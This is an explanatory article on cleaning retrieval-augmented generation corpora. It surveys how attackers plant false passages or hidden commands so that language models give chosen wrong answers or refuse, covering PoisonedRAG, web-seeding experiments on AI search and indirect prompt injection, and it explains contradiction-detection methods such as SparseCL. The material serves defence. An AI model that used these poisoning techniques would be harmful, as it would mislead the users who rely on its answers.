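# Cleaning a retrieval corpus: finding and removing contradictory or planted documents before a language model answers from them

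## How a question-answering system retrieves documents, and how false ones get in

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program fetches passages from a document collection, called the corpus, and a language model uses them to answer a question. The corpus may be an encyclopedia, an archive of news stories, a company's internal files or, for AI search engines, the results of a live web search. Corpus cleaning means finding false, outdated or manipulative passages and keeping them away from the model.

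*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the method its name. A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training, and changing that takes more training. Lewis and colleagues instead connected a model to a copy of Wikipedia, then tested how its answers changed when they swapped in a copy from a different year. They listed 82 world leaders' offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018 and asked the system who held each one. With the 2016 Wikipedia it named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 Wikipedia it named 68% of the 2018 leaders. When the copy and the leaders were from different years, accuracy fell to 12% and 4%. The model was the same throughout, so the difference came from the corpus.

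Lewis and colleagues counted this as an advantage, because people can update the system by editing text. They also conceded that Wikipedia, or any other outside source, will probably never be entirely factual. Anyone who can edit the corpus can change the system's answers, either by mistake or by deliberately adding false information.

### From question to answer

Before anyone asks a question, the system cuts its documents into passages, the units it stores, searches and shows to the model. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. An embedding model then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. The tests of *CleanBase*, a method for finding planted documents (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), used embeddings of 768 numbers.

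Training shapes these lists so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The usual measure of that is cosine similarity. For two embeddings u and v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where u · v means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the products, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. A score of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. For the two-number embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Some systems skip the division and use the plain product, in which case longer vectors score higher.

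When a user asks a question, the system embeds it too, scores it against the stored passages and keeps the k highest-scoring ones, where k is a small number chosen by the builder. Large systems use an index that finds the top scores approximately, without computing every one. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), a widely used study of attacks on RAG, gave the model five of 2,681,468 passages, or about one in 536,000.

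The system then assembles a prompt, which is the text the language model reads. Zou and colleagues began theirs by instructing the model to answer briefly from the passages below, and to say it doesn't know if they don't contain the answer. The five passages follow, then the question. Finally, the model writes its reply.

No step in this chain tests whether a passage is true. Similarity measures how close a passage is to the question in subject and wording, and a false passage about ice hockey can match a question about the sport as closely as a true one. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) points out that the retriever will return any document that looks close to the question, whatever its accuracy.

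### One question, with and without a false passage

Zou and colleagues used the question of who wrote the song "What Child Is This?" in their experiments. In a clean corpus, one of the passages nearest to the question describes a Christmas carol whose lyrics William Chatterton Dix wrote in 1865. The system retrieves this passage, and the model reads it and answers Dix.

Now somebody adds one passage that credits the carol to John Newton, which enlarges the corpus by less than a millionth. For the answer to change, the new passage must rank among the first five for this question, because the model receives only those five. It must also lead the model to answer "Newton," even if the Dix passage is right beside it.

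Either can fail. In the example Zou and colleagues print, GPT-4 had both accounts in its prompt and answered Dix. That outcome was more lucky than reliable, since their test system gave the attacker's answer about half the time when exactly one of the five retrieved passages was planted. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one planted text per question, and its attacks still change the answers on several datasets.

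The system still answers most other questions as before. The attacker wants this because a corpus owner who checks the system on a general sample of questions will probably notice nothing. But a planted passage can also be retrieved for questions it wasn't meant for. Zou and colleagues found that a false passage planted for a question about the number of Death Stars in Star Wars also turned up when they asked how many seasons *The Clone Wars* has.

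### Four kinds of bad passage

Many conflicts in a corpus are natural contradictions, which nobody planted. They can come from typing errors, real disagreement between experts, or outdated documents. For example, a corpus that combined the 2016 and 2018 copies of Wikipedia would name two different presidents of Peru, though both passages were correct when editors wrote them. *SparseCL* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a paper on searching for contradictions, treats such conflicts as an ordinary part of any large corpus and distinguishes them from documents that an attacker writes.

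Natural contradictions are hard to use for testing because nobody has a full list of them, so researchers make their own. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite true passages to contradict the originals while matching their length and style. One original describes ice hockey as a contact sport in which skaters shoot a rubber puck into a net. The rewrite describes it as a non-contact sport played on grass, in which players kick a soft leather ball. Such a rewrite has a true counterpart in the corpus and is not targeted at a particular question. Because nearly every fact is changed, it is probably also easier to recognise than a real error, which may be a single wrong date.

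An attacker who plants a passage picks a question and a false answer to it (in the standard example, that Tim Cook runs OpenAI), then writes text meant to be retrieved for that question and to lead the model to that answer. The planted passage often contradicts something in the corpus, as the Newton passage contradicts the Dix passage. But if the corpus holds nothing else on the subject, the planted passage is the only evidence the model gets, and a search for contradictions has nothing to compare it with. Attackers also tend to plant several passages for one question, and Jin and colleagues use the similarity between them as a clue that they were planted.

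Other passages contain hidden commands to the language model, such as an order to return a fixed answer. The model receives its builder's instructions and the retrieved passages in one stretch of text, so it may obey a command in a passage. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Such a passage may make no factual claim, so comparing it with other passages is of little use. Scanning for command-like wording can work, but Jin and colleagues found that such scans do much worse when attackers omit or paraphrase the explicit command.

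Papers differ on whether hidden instructions and false facts are separate problems. Mohanty and colleagues separate them because hidden instructions hijack the model's behaviour, while false facts corrupt a piece of knowledge. Jin and colleagues call both "prompt injection". A detector that scores well against prompt injection may therefore have been tested on hidden instructions, false facts or both, and a reader has to check which attacks the test included.

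### Who can write to a corpus

Public wikis are the clearest case, since anyone can edit them. Other editors undo most vandalism, but dataset builders often work from a snapshot, which keeps any false edits present when it was taken. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) conservatively estimates that an attacker could get false text into 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents this way if nobody took further precautions. The paper studied training data, but a RAG corpus built from the same snapshot would contain the same false text.

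An attacker can get a false document into a system that searches the live web just by publishing a page. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, invented a concept that had not appeared online before and used ordinary accounts to post about it on public platforms. Within seven days, 8 of the 10 AI search services they monitored had cited the posts. Of 22 publishing platforms that these services draw on, 15 had low or medium barriers to both opening an account and posting. The researchers also paid a marketing firm $14 to publish 13 posts about a made-up research topic, and one search service cited the firm's material within an hour.

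Where the text appears matters a lot. Liu and colleagues put up to 40 posts on their own website, and no service cited them within a week. But a BBC technology reporter got a false claim repeated with one article on a personal site that had little traffic. The article said the reporter had come first among technology journalists in a hot dog contest in South Dakota, and Google and ChatGPT were repeating it within 24 hours, as the reporter recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. One anecdote cannot overturn a controlled test, and an established journalist's site may rank higher in search engines than a new one. Still, the anecdote suggests that site owners cannot rely on obscurity to keep a false page out of an answer.

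An attacker may be able to add false text to an existing page instead of creating a new one. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied agents that run many web searches and write a report from the results. Across 176 questions, pages that the public can write on, such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles, made up 17 to 23% of the URLs that three open systems retrieved. The systems repeatedly retrieved the same few pages for different questions on one topic, so a comment on one of those pages could affect many reports. After an early version of the paper became public, several online communities reported that somebody had already targeted them in this way.

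In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues object that most research on planted passages assumes the attacker can write to the corpus, which they consider often unrealistic for private or curated collections. Outsiders cannot post to a shared company folder, for example, although Zou and colleagues note that an insider can. In such a folder, superseded policies and forgotten drafts are probably a more common source of wrong answers than sabotage, so natural contradictions are worth checking for first.

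### What the attacker knows

Experiments on planted passages usually let the attacker add a few texts and do little else. In the set-up of Zou and colleagues, which later work has largely copied, the attacker cannot read the corpus or query the language model. The set-up has two versions, which differ in what the attacker knows about the retriever, the part of the system that embeds and ranks the passages. The attacker has no access to the retriever in the black-box setting and has its full parameters in the white-box setting. The white-box setting is plausible because some systems use public retrievers. ChatRTX, a RAG program from the chipmaker NVIDIA, uses by default an embedding model that anyone can download.

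*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tabulates these assumptions for 13 published attacks. One requires the attacker to know what the corpus contains, six require the retriever's parameters, and none requires access to the language model's internals. Ten require the attacker to know the target question beforehand. Of the common assumptions, this is the hardest to meet for an attacker who wants to mislead real users, because their wording varies.

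Six of the 13 attacks in the table are also meant to make the system refuse to answer, rather than give a false answer. Three of them target a chosen question, and the system typically replies that it does not know. The other three cause a refusal whenever a certain trigger phrase appears, such as a company's name. A cleaner that looks only for false facts could miss the passages used in these attacks.

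### Where cleaning can act

Contradiction detection means deciding whether one passage conflicts with another. Finding a conflict does not show which passage is correct, as Xu and colleagues stress about their own method. A false positive is a valid passage that the cleaner flags, and the false positive rate is the share of all valid passages that it flags. A false negative is a bad passage that the cleaner misses. For planted passages, the false negative rate is the share that it misses.

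A corpus owner can check each document before adding it to the collection. This takes little work, since each document needs only one look, and it can catch crude commands or garbled text. But a planted passage may look normal on its own. The owner can also search the stored corpus, comparing passages with one another to find contradictions or suspicious clusters. Both are forms of offline cleaning, which is done before users ask questions and, as Jin and colleagues emphasise, adds no delay to the answers. However, the cleaner must process millions of passages without knowing which ones any user will need.

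Question-time filtering turns that around. The system retrieves its passages as usual and checks only those few, just before the model answers. It knows the question, and it can catch a passage that arrived yesterday. It must also repeat the work for every question, so each user waits longer. Operators of live web search have little choice here, because they do not control the pages and cannot clean the web in advance. (A builder can also retrain the language model to resist bad passages, but that leaves the corpus as it was, and many commercial models do not allow it.)

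An owner can combine these. Mohanty and colleagues built a system with one check on entry, another on the retrieved passages and a third on the answer, where three different language models had to agree. They reasoned that an attacker would have to get past all three checks at once. The combination worked very well against planted passages from earlier research. But when they tried an attacker who adapted to the entry check and got past it, the two later checks gave little protection, because both relied on the same retrieved passages and the planted ones misled both.

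## What planted passages do to retrieval and to answers

Before cleaning a corpus, its owner can test on a copy how much harm false passages would do. The owner collects test questions, notes which passages answer each one, and records what the system retrieves and replies. The owner then adds some false passages, keeps a list of them, asks the same questions again, and measures the damage by comparing the two sets of results. This test shows how vulnerable the system is, but not whether the corpus already contains planted passages. Most published figures on planted passages come from such tests on public question sets.

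### Damage to retrieval

The common score for a ranked list of passages is NDCG@10, which stands for normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results. A right passage at rank i earns 1/log₂(i + 1) points, so it is worth less the further down it stands. False and irrelevant passages earn nothing. The points add up to the discounted cumulative gain:

DCG@10 = rel₁/log₂2 + rel₂/log₂3 + … + rel₁₀/log₂11

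where relᵢ is 1 if the passage at rank i is right and 0 if it isn't. (Some question sets grade passages as more or less relevant, and relᵢ can then be larger than 1.) Dividing by the DCG of the best possible order gives NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1. Researchers average it over all the test questions, as Xu and colleagues did when they measured what their rewritten passages cost in retrieval on HotpotQA and MS MARCO.

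Suppose three true passages answer a question and the system ranks them first, second and third. They earn 1, 0.631 and 0.5 points, or 2.131 in total. No order could do better, so NDCG@10 is 1.0. Now somebody plants three false passages, which take ranks 1, 3 and 5. The true passages move to ranks 2, 4 and 6, where they earn 0.631, 0.431 and 0.356 points, or 1.418 in total. NDCG@10 falls to 1.418/2.131, or about 0.67.

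All three true passages are still among the first ten, but if the system gives the model only the first five, three of those are false and two are true. An attack can also leave NDCG@10 unchanged. If the false passages had landed at ranks 4, 5 and 6, the score would have stayed at 1.0, although two of them would have reached the model. An owner should therefore also count how often a planted passage gets into the retrieved set.

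Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, tested the effect of planted documents on collections including SciFact, which has 5,183 scientific documents and 300 test questions. They searched it with BM25, the standard keyword search method, which scores a document by the question's words it contains and gives rare words more weight. For each question in turn, they added five documents aimed at that question, about 0.1% of the collection. NDCG@10, a measure of how high relevant documents rank in the first ten results, fell from 0.662 to 0.255, and at least one planted document appeared in the first ten results for every question.

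Yet a right document still appeared among the first ten for 74% of the questions, compared with 80% before. Most of the loss came from right documents moving down the list. For example, if a question has one right document and five false ones push it from rank 1 to rank 6, the question's score drops from 1.0 to 0.36. When Sung and colleagues left the planted documents for all 300 questions in the collection at the same time, a right document appeared for only 55% of the questions. Planted documents then made up 22% of the collection, and those aimed at one question were turning up for others.

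### From retrieval to the answer

Sung and colleagues did not have a model answer the questions, so their figures show only what a model would have read, and a model may ignore a false passage it reads. An early comparison by Zou and colleagues shows that retrieval can be a poor guide to how often a system gives the attacker's answer. They used Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real Google searches with answers in Wikipedia. When they planted texts that matched the question but made no false claim, the system retrieved all of them but gave the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. With false claims that were not written to match the question, the system retrieved about half of the texts and gave the attacker's answer 69% of the time.

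Looking only at answers can also mislead if researchers put the attacker's text straight into the prompt, because an attack that works there may never be retrieved. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven ways of hiding text in a product listing so that a shopping assistant would recommend the product. The researchers altered listings that normally ranked tenth, then ranked them against the other listings, and about a fifth dropped out of the top ten. The attack that had raised products the most when placed straight into the prompt lost 41% of its listings at this stage, because the added text weakened the match between listing and search. These attacks mostly try to steer the model with instructions or persuasion, so the exact percentages may not carry over to false facts.

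The usual measure of damage to answers is the attack success rate, the share of targeted questions that get the attacker's chosen answer, but papers calculate it differently. Suppose an attacker targets 100 questions, the system retrieves a planted passage for 40 of them, and the model gives the attacker's answer to 20. *GuardRAG* (2026) counts all the targeted questions, so its rate would be 20%. *RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026) counts only questions for which a planted passage was among the retrieved candidates, so its rate would be 50%, provided that the planted passage also outranked the right one each time. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) counts an attack as successful once the retriever returns a planted passage, without requiring a model to answer, so its rate would be 40%.

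Researchers also have to decide when a reply counts as the attacker's answer. Zou and colleagues searched each reply for the attacker's wording. When the false answer was that John Williams wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera*, GPT-4 replied that he did so in an alternate universe but that in reality Andrew Lloyd Webber did. The search counted this reply as a success for the attacker. Such cases were rare in their experiments. For GPT-4 on NQ, the attack's success rate was 97% by text search and 92% by human judgment.

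The gap can be much wider. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, planted one passage for each of 100 questions from HotpotQA, a set whose questions usually need facts from two Wikipedia articles. A text search found the attacker's answer in 60 replies. A language model judge found that only 35 replies endorsed it and could not decide on 9. Where the judge gave a clear verdict, human readers agreed with it in 64 of 69 cases. Even before planting, 17 replies contained the attacker's wording. Without a clean run, a corpus owner would attribute those to the planted passages as well.

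### PoisonedRAG, the founding result

For their 2024 PoisonedRAG experiments, Zou and colleagues took 100 questions each from NQ, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, a set of search-engine questions with web documents from Bing. The three collections each held between 2.7 and 8.8 million passages. For each question, GPT-4 made up a wrong answer, and the researchers planted five short passages supporting it.

With Google's PaLM 2 answering the questions and the attacker unable to access the retriever, the attack succeeded on 97% of the questions from NQ, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS MARCO. Before the attack, the same system had answered 70%, 80% and 83% of them correctly. Seven other models of the time resisted the attack little better, and its success rate was between 88% and 99% across all eight.

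This set-up favours the attacker. Five planted passages compete for the five places in the prompt, and in these tests they took 89 to 100% of them, so the model often saw no true passage at all. Zou and colleagues therefore also fixed the number of planted passages among the five that the model read:

| Planted passages among the five | NQ | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
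| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The top rows matter most for someone cleaning a corpus. If a cleaner finds four of five planted passages, then on these figures the remaining one would still mislead the model about half the time if the system retrieved it. Removing most of the planted passages lowers the risk, but less than proportionally.

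### How many planted passages, and how many true ones

Open models released since PaLM 2 are about as easy to mislead in this way as it was. Dahal and Xiong reused the PoisonedRAG passages with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. With one planted passage per question, the attacker's answer appeared in 60 of 100 replies on HotpotQA and 64 on NQ. With five, it appeared in 96 and 92. A Llama model almost nine times the size gave nearly the same results on HotpotQA (57 with one passage and 95 with five), although it produced the attacker's wording less often on the clean corpus.

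A single planted passage can be enough to produce the attacker's answer. In 91 of the 92 successful five-passage attacks on NQ, at least one passage did so without the others. Planting more passages mainly raises the odds that a persuasive one reaches the model and that true passages don't. It also makes the attack easier to detect for a method like CleanBase, which looks for groups of planted passages.

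*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* contains the stronger claim that attacks like PoisonedRAG work only when the retrieved texts include more planted ones than ones with the correct answer. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with how often one planted passage succeeds, but in these tests that passage usually competes with only one correct passage, and sometimes with none. Zhang and colleagues checked the standard NQ collection for their 2025 benchmark of 13 attacks and found that for most questions, only one of the first five passages retrieved contains the correct answer.

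To see what happens against more opposition, Zhang and colleagues made two enlarged versions of each of five collections, adding a moderate or a large number of passages that give correct answers. PoisonedRAG, without access to the retriever, then had these success rates:

| Question set | Standard | Some correct passages added | Many correct passages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 62% | 11% | 3% |
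| HotpotQA | 81% | 20% | 5% |
| MS MARCO | 81% | 30% | 8% |
| BoolQ | 65% | 35% | 11% |
| SQuAD | 91% | 21% | 4% |

The added passages take some of the five places, so the system retrieves fewer planted ones. On NQ, the benchmark's score for how completely the planted passages filled the retrieved set fell from 0.96 to 0.48 and then to 0.19. The added passages also give the model evidence against the planted passages that remain. But one attack, which gets as much effect as possible from each planted text, weakened more slowly and still succeeded on 12 to 44% of the questions in the largest collections.

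This is encouraging for popular subjects that many independent pages cover. It helps much less with an obscure fact that appears only once in the corpus, and few owners could write several accurate passages on everything their users might ask. Careless cleaning that deletes true passages along with false ones also removes accurate information and presumably makes the next planted passage more likely to affect answers.

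The standard NQ figure of 62% is far below the 97% that Zou and colleagues reported. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the answering model, because they used GPT-4o-mini and the original study used PaLM 2. They also scored the attack differently, using a language model to judge the replies and leaving out any question to which the system already gave the attacker's answer without an attack. The two percentages therefore measure slightly different things, and the later one is probably the better guide.

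Giving the model more passages to read can reduce attack success, but the effect depends on what the corpus contains. Zou and colleagues found that attack success fell once the system retrieved more passages than they had planted. Zhang and colleagues raised the number retrieved from 5 to as many as 30 on the standard NQ collection and found that most attacks stayed highly effective, because the extra passages were mostly irrelevant. In the enlarged collections, retrieving more passages brought in more planted ones but also more correct ones, and most attacks did not become more successful.

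### How much the answering model matters

The benchmark also compared ten answering models available in 2025. PoisonedRAG's success rate on NQ ranged from 54% against GPT-4o to 76% against Google's Gemini. The models differed more when the planted text contained a command instead of a false claim. One such attack succeeded 65% of the time against Anthropic's Claude and between 83 and 94% of the time against the other nine. A model that resists planted commands fairly well may still accept a plausible false statement, as PoisonedRAG succeeded against Claude 56% of the time.

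Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, found a wider spread among five models, from 7 successes in 15 attempts against GPT-5.3 to 14 in 15 against Llama 4. With 15 attempts per model, a few different outcomes would change these rates considerably. The planted documents were meant to make the model pass on harmful technical instructions, which it may refuse to do because of its safety training. That training would not help against a false date or a wrong songwriter. Newer models have come out since both comparisons, so an owner should run the trial with the model that will answer the users.

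### Keyword search and embedding search

Switching embedding models seems to offer little protection against PoisonedRAG. Zou and colleagues tried three models on NQ, and the attack succeeded 95 to 97% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also found all three models they tested vulnerable. In their tests, cosine similarity held up somewhat better than the dot product, especially when the attacker knew the retriever's parameters, probably because an attacker cannot raise the cosine score by making a vector longer. The choice of model matters more for other attacks. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) reports large differences between retrievers, and between datasets, in how often planted documents reached the first 20 results.

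In July 2026, Kumar and colleagues reported that their planted passages barely affected keyword search. They used 1,000 NQ questions and had a language model rewrite some of the right passages to include invented facts, contradictions or faulty reasoning. They tested four levels of planting, with rewrites for 5 to 30% of the questions. With ordinary embedding search, the attack succeeded on 2.9 to 10.1% of the questions for which a planted passage was among the candidates. With BM25, a keyword search method, it never succeeded at the three lower levels and succeeded on 1.1% at the 30% level.

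Their explanation is that the rewrites changed the meaning of a passage but kept most of its keywords, so they gained no advantage in a word-based ranking. This is plausible but perhaps incomplete, because even without an attack, BM25 placed the right passage in the top five for only 7% of the questions in this test, compared with 28% for embedding search. BM25 may therefore have had few chances to rank a rewritten passage above the right one.

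The samples are also small, with only 33 to 190 questions counted at each level, and Kumar and colleagues ran each condition once. The highest rate for embedding search, 10.1%, is 7 of 69 questions, and the lowest, 2.9%, is 4 of 139. They describe the result as a limit of their own attack, not as a defence, and expect that a real attacker would write for keyword search too.

When Sung and colleagues tested documents of that kind, aimed at the words of the question, BM25 lost its apparent advantage. Its NDCG@10 on SciFact fell by 61%, while that of BGE-small, an embedding model, fell by 62%, from 0.713 to 0.271. For the 162 longer SciFact questions, they also built planted documents around just two randomly chosen words, about a fifth of the useful words in the question. A system that merged keyword and embedding rankings still placed at least one of these documents in the first ten results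 for 39.5% of the questions, and for 89.5% when four words were used. An attacker who can only guess how users will phrase a question may therefore still succeed, at least in retrieval.

Merging keyword and embedding search stops some attacks. Thornton planted pairs of documents designed for embedding search in a collection of 67,941 computer security posts. Embedding search returned both documents among the first five results in 19 of 50 attempts, while the merged search did so in none. But when the attacker designed the documents for both kinds of search, the merged search returned both in 20 to 44% of attempts, on a smaller sample of the posts. In a sample of Wikipedia articles, the original attack got both documents retrieved in all 25 attempts, with or without keyword search.

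Sung and colleagues tested a ranking that merged BM25 with an older embedding method, and it resisted planted documents no better than BM25 alone. Planting one document per SciFact question put a planted document in the top ten for every question and cut NDCG@10 from 0.465 to 0.328. Planting five per question cut it to 0.183.

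## Searching for contradicting passages without comparing every pair

Cleaning a real corpus means finding conflicts without a list of the false passages. A corpus of n passages contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could be compared, so the 2.68 million passages of the NQ collection make about 3.6 trillion pairs. Doubling the size of the collection would roughly quadruple that number.

Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues (2026), in *No More Free Lunch*, distinguish tasks whose work grows in proportion to the size of the collection from tasks whose work grows with its square or faster. Finding one fact in 100 documents takes at most 100 checks, but finding every contradiction among them can take 4,950, one for each pair. To test whether a language model can get around this by taking in the whole collection at once, they trained a separate copy of a 4-billion-parameter model for each of 22 tasks, on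 inputs of 2,000 to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). As the input grew, the average score fell from 0.91 to 0.79 on the proportional tasks. On the harder ones, which included finding contradictory claims from medical abstracts, it fell from 0.85 to 0.51. At 128,000 tokens, which is far beyond the training lengths but only about a thousand passages of 100 words, the models kept just 4 to 14% of their 32,000-token scores on the harder tasks tested at that length.

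The search is much smaller if the owner starts from one passage and looks only for others that contradict it. That takes one comparison per stored passage, or 2.68 million on NQ. Most of the methods below solve this smaller problem, and the owner can cover the whole corpus by repeating the search for every passage.

### Why similarity search is not enough

A RAG system can already use its embedding index to find passages on the same subject quickly. Contradicting passages usually share a subject, so they lie close together in the index, but so do passages that agree. *Contradiction Retrieval via Contrastive Learning with Sparsity* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the SparseCL paper, measured this with the BGE embedding model on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by how the two sentences relate. The average cosine similarity was 0.77 when one sentence implied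 the other, 0.55 when the two contradicted each other and 0.38 for random pairs. A search for the most similar texts will therefore tend to return passages that agree before those that contradict.

Retraining the embedding model can't consistently place contradicting texts close together and agreeing texts far apart. Suppose passages A and B both credit "What Child Is This?" to Dix, and passage C credits it to Newton. C contradicts both A and B, so it would have to lie close to each of them, which would keep A and B close together even though they agree. Xu and colleagues prove this for cosine similarity. By their argument, if cos(A, C) and cos(B, C) are both at least 1 − ε, then cos(A, B) is at least 1 − 4ε. For example, if the first two cosines are 0.95, cos(A, B) is at least 0.80.

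Contradiction doesn't carry over from one text to the next the way closeness does, because two passages that contradict a third often agree with each other. After BGE was trained on SNLI with ordinary cosine similarity, the average similarity was 0.885 for contradicting pairs and 0.886 for pairs in which one text implies the other.

Newer embedding models still have trouble telling a statement from its opposite. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model reverse one statement in a document and leave the rest unchanged. One edit changed the claim that a child's white blood cell count will return to normal into the claim that it often remains elevated. They built about 63,000 pairs of original and edited documents and compared the scores of the two copies in a search on their topic. When the edit changed less than 2% of the text, the embedding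 models Qwen3 and Jina scored the original higher in 58% and 56% of pairs, only slightly better than chance, while BM25 did so in 84%.

BM25 probably ranks the original higher because the edit removes words that match the search, so this result doesn't show that keyword search can detect negation. An embedding search on the topic will tend to return both copies together, which helps someone cleaning a corpus, but their scores won't show that they disagree.

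### Reading both texts together

A cross-encoder is a model that reads two texts together and returns one score for the pair. It can compare each word of one text with each word of the other, so it can learn to recognise contradictions directly. But it has to run in full for every pair, whereas an embedding model processes each passage once, after which comparing two passages takes only simple arithmetic.

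Xu and colleagues timed both. Two cross-encoders took 0.88 and 1.60 seconds to compare one text with 100 others. Computing SparseCL's sparsity score from stored embeddings took 0.0029 and 0.0036 seconds. They describe the cross-encoder as at least 200 times slower, and these particular timings give ratios of about 300 and 445. At the faster speed of each kind, the NQ collection would take this long:

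| Comparison | Cross-encoder | Stored embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| One passage with 1,000 candidates | 9 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| One passage with the whole corpus | 6.6 hours | 78 seconds |
| Every passage with 1,000 candidates each | 274 days | 22 hours |
| Every pair in the corpus | about 1,000 years | 3.3 years |

More machines and larger batches would shorten all of these times, so the ratios matter more than the absolute figures. Checking every pair is unreasonable even with the fast method, so practical systems first shortlist candidates.

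How well a cross-encoder finds contradictions also depends on its training. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) searched for arguments that support or attack a given claim. With Qwen3 as the embedding model, 39.7% of the results were about the right claim but took the wrong side. Re-ranking them with a standard cross-encoder lowered this only to 38.5%. Such models normally learn to judge relevance, and an argument on the wrong side is still relevant. Models trained to recognise contradiction do better, and they are more useful for confirming conflicts on a shortlist than for searching a corpus.

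### How SparseCL scores a pair

SparseCL is designed to find contradictions as quickly as embeddings can be compared. Xu and colleagues start from an idealised embedding in which each number stands for one identifiable piece of meaning. The Dix and Newton passages would then have the same numbers for the carol, its subject and its date, and different numbers only for the lyricist. Their difference would be sparse, with a few large entries and the rest close to zero. A passage about something else would differ in most entries.

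Real embeddings are not this tidy, and nobody knows how to construct the ideal one. The researchers therefore train a model so that contradicting passages have sparse differences. They measure sparsity with a formula named after Hoyer. For two embeddings h₁ and h₂ with d numbers each,

Hoyer(h₁, h₂) = (√d − ‖h₁ − h₂‖₁ / ‖h₁ − h₂‖₂) / (√d − 1)

where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the entries of v with their minus signs dropped, and ‖v‖₂ is the ordinary length of v. The result runs from 0 to 1.

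Suppose two embeddings of 100 numbers differ by the same amount a in k places and agree everywhere else. The absolute differences sum to ka and the difference vector has length a√k, so the ratio of sum to length is √k. Since √d is 10, the score is (10 − √k)/9.

| Places that differ | Ratio | Hoyer sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.89 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 |

The amount a cancels out, so two embeddings that differ by 0.001 in only one coordinate get the same score of 1.0 as two that differ by 10 in that coordinate. Hoyer sparsity therefore does not measure how far apart two embeddings are.

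Hoyer sparsity also avoids the geometric problem with cosine similarity. Xu and colleagues give an example with three embeddings, A = (1, 0, 0, …, 0), B = (1, 0, 0.001, …, 0.001) and C = (0, 1, 0, …, 0). If each has 100 dimensions, A and C score 0.95, B and C also score 0.95, and A and B score only 0.01. The measure can therefore represent C as contradicting both A and B while A and B agree.

### Training on contradictions

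For training, the researchers took passages from HotpotQA and MS MARCO and had GPT-4 write three paraphrases and three contradictions of each. They then removed the human-written originals because GPT-4's style is easy to recognise, and the model could have learned to tell human text from machine text rather than to identify contradictions.

Each training example is a triple: a paraphrase of the original passage, a contradiction that should differ sparsely from that paraphrase, and a second paraphrase that should not differ sparsely from the first. Three paraphrases and three contradictions give nine triples per original passage. Models that judge how sentences relate are usually trained the opposite way, to match the text that agrees.

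The training then minimises this loss for each triple i in a batch of N:

lossᵢ = −log [ exp(Hoyer(hᵢ, hᵢ⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ ( exp(Hoyer(hᵢ, hⱼ⁺)/τ) + exp(Hoyer(hᵢ, hⱼ⁻)/τ) ) ]

hᵢ is the embedding of the first paraphrase, hᵢ⁺ that of its contradiction and hᵢ⁻ that of the second paraphrase. The sum runs over all triples in the batch, so the other passages in the batch serve as further wrong answers. The loss is small when the passage's own contradiction has a much higher sparsity score than everything else. The temperature τ sets how strongly differences in sparsity affect the loss. At 0.02, the value the researchers used for BGE, raising a sparsity score by 0.1 makes its term about 150 times larger.

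Before training, the median sparsity on HotpotQA was 0.212 for random pairs, 0.211 for paraphrases and 0.211 for contradictions. A difference made up of 768 random numbers drawn from a bell curve also scores about 0.21, so ordinary embeddings showed no sign of the intended pattern. After training, the medians were 0.212 for random pairs, 0.281 for paraphrases and 0.632 for contradictions.

### Combining sparsity with similarity

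SparseCL adds the sparsity score to an ordinary cosine similarity:

F(q, p) = cos(E(q), E(p)) + α · Hoyer(Eₛ(q), Eₛ(p))

Here q is the passage to check and p is a candidate. E is a standard embedding model and Eₛ is the specially trained one, so the owner must store two embeddings for every passage. The number α sets how much weight sparsity gets.

The cosine term keeps the search on topic. In a test on debate arguments, Xu and colleagues found that sparsity alone scored an NDCG@10 of 0.561, below the 0.658 for plain cosine similarity from an untrained BGE model. Cosine similarity from a trained BGE model scored 0.687, and adding sparsity raised this to 0.722.

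In one search from the same debates, cosine similarity alone ranked three paraphrases of the argument first and the correct counter-argument fourth. With α at 1.78, the top paraphrase's cosine of 0.940 and sparsity of 0.374 gave a sum of 1.61. The counter-argument had a lower cosine, 0.794, but a higher sparsity, 0.499, for a sum of 1.68. Ranking by the sum moved the counter-argument to first place and the top paraphrase to fourth.

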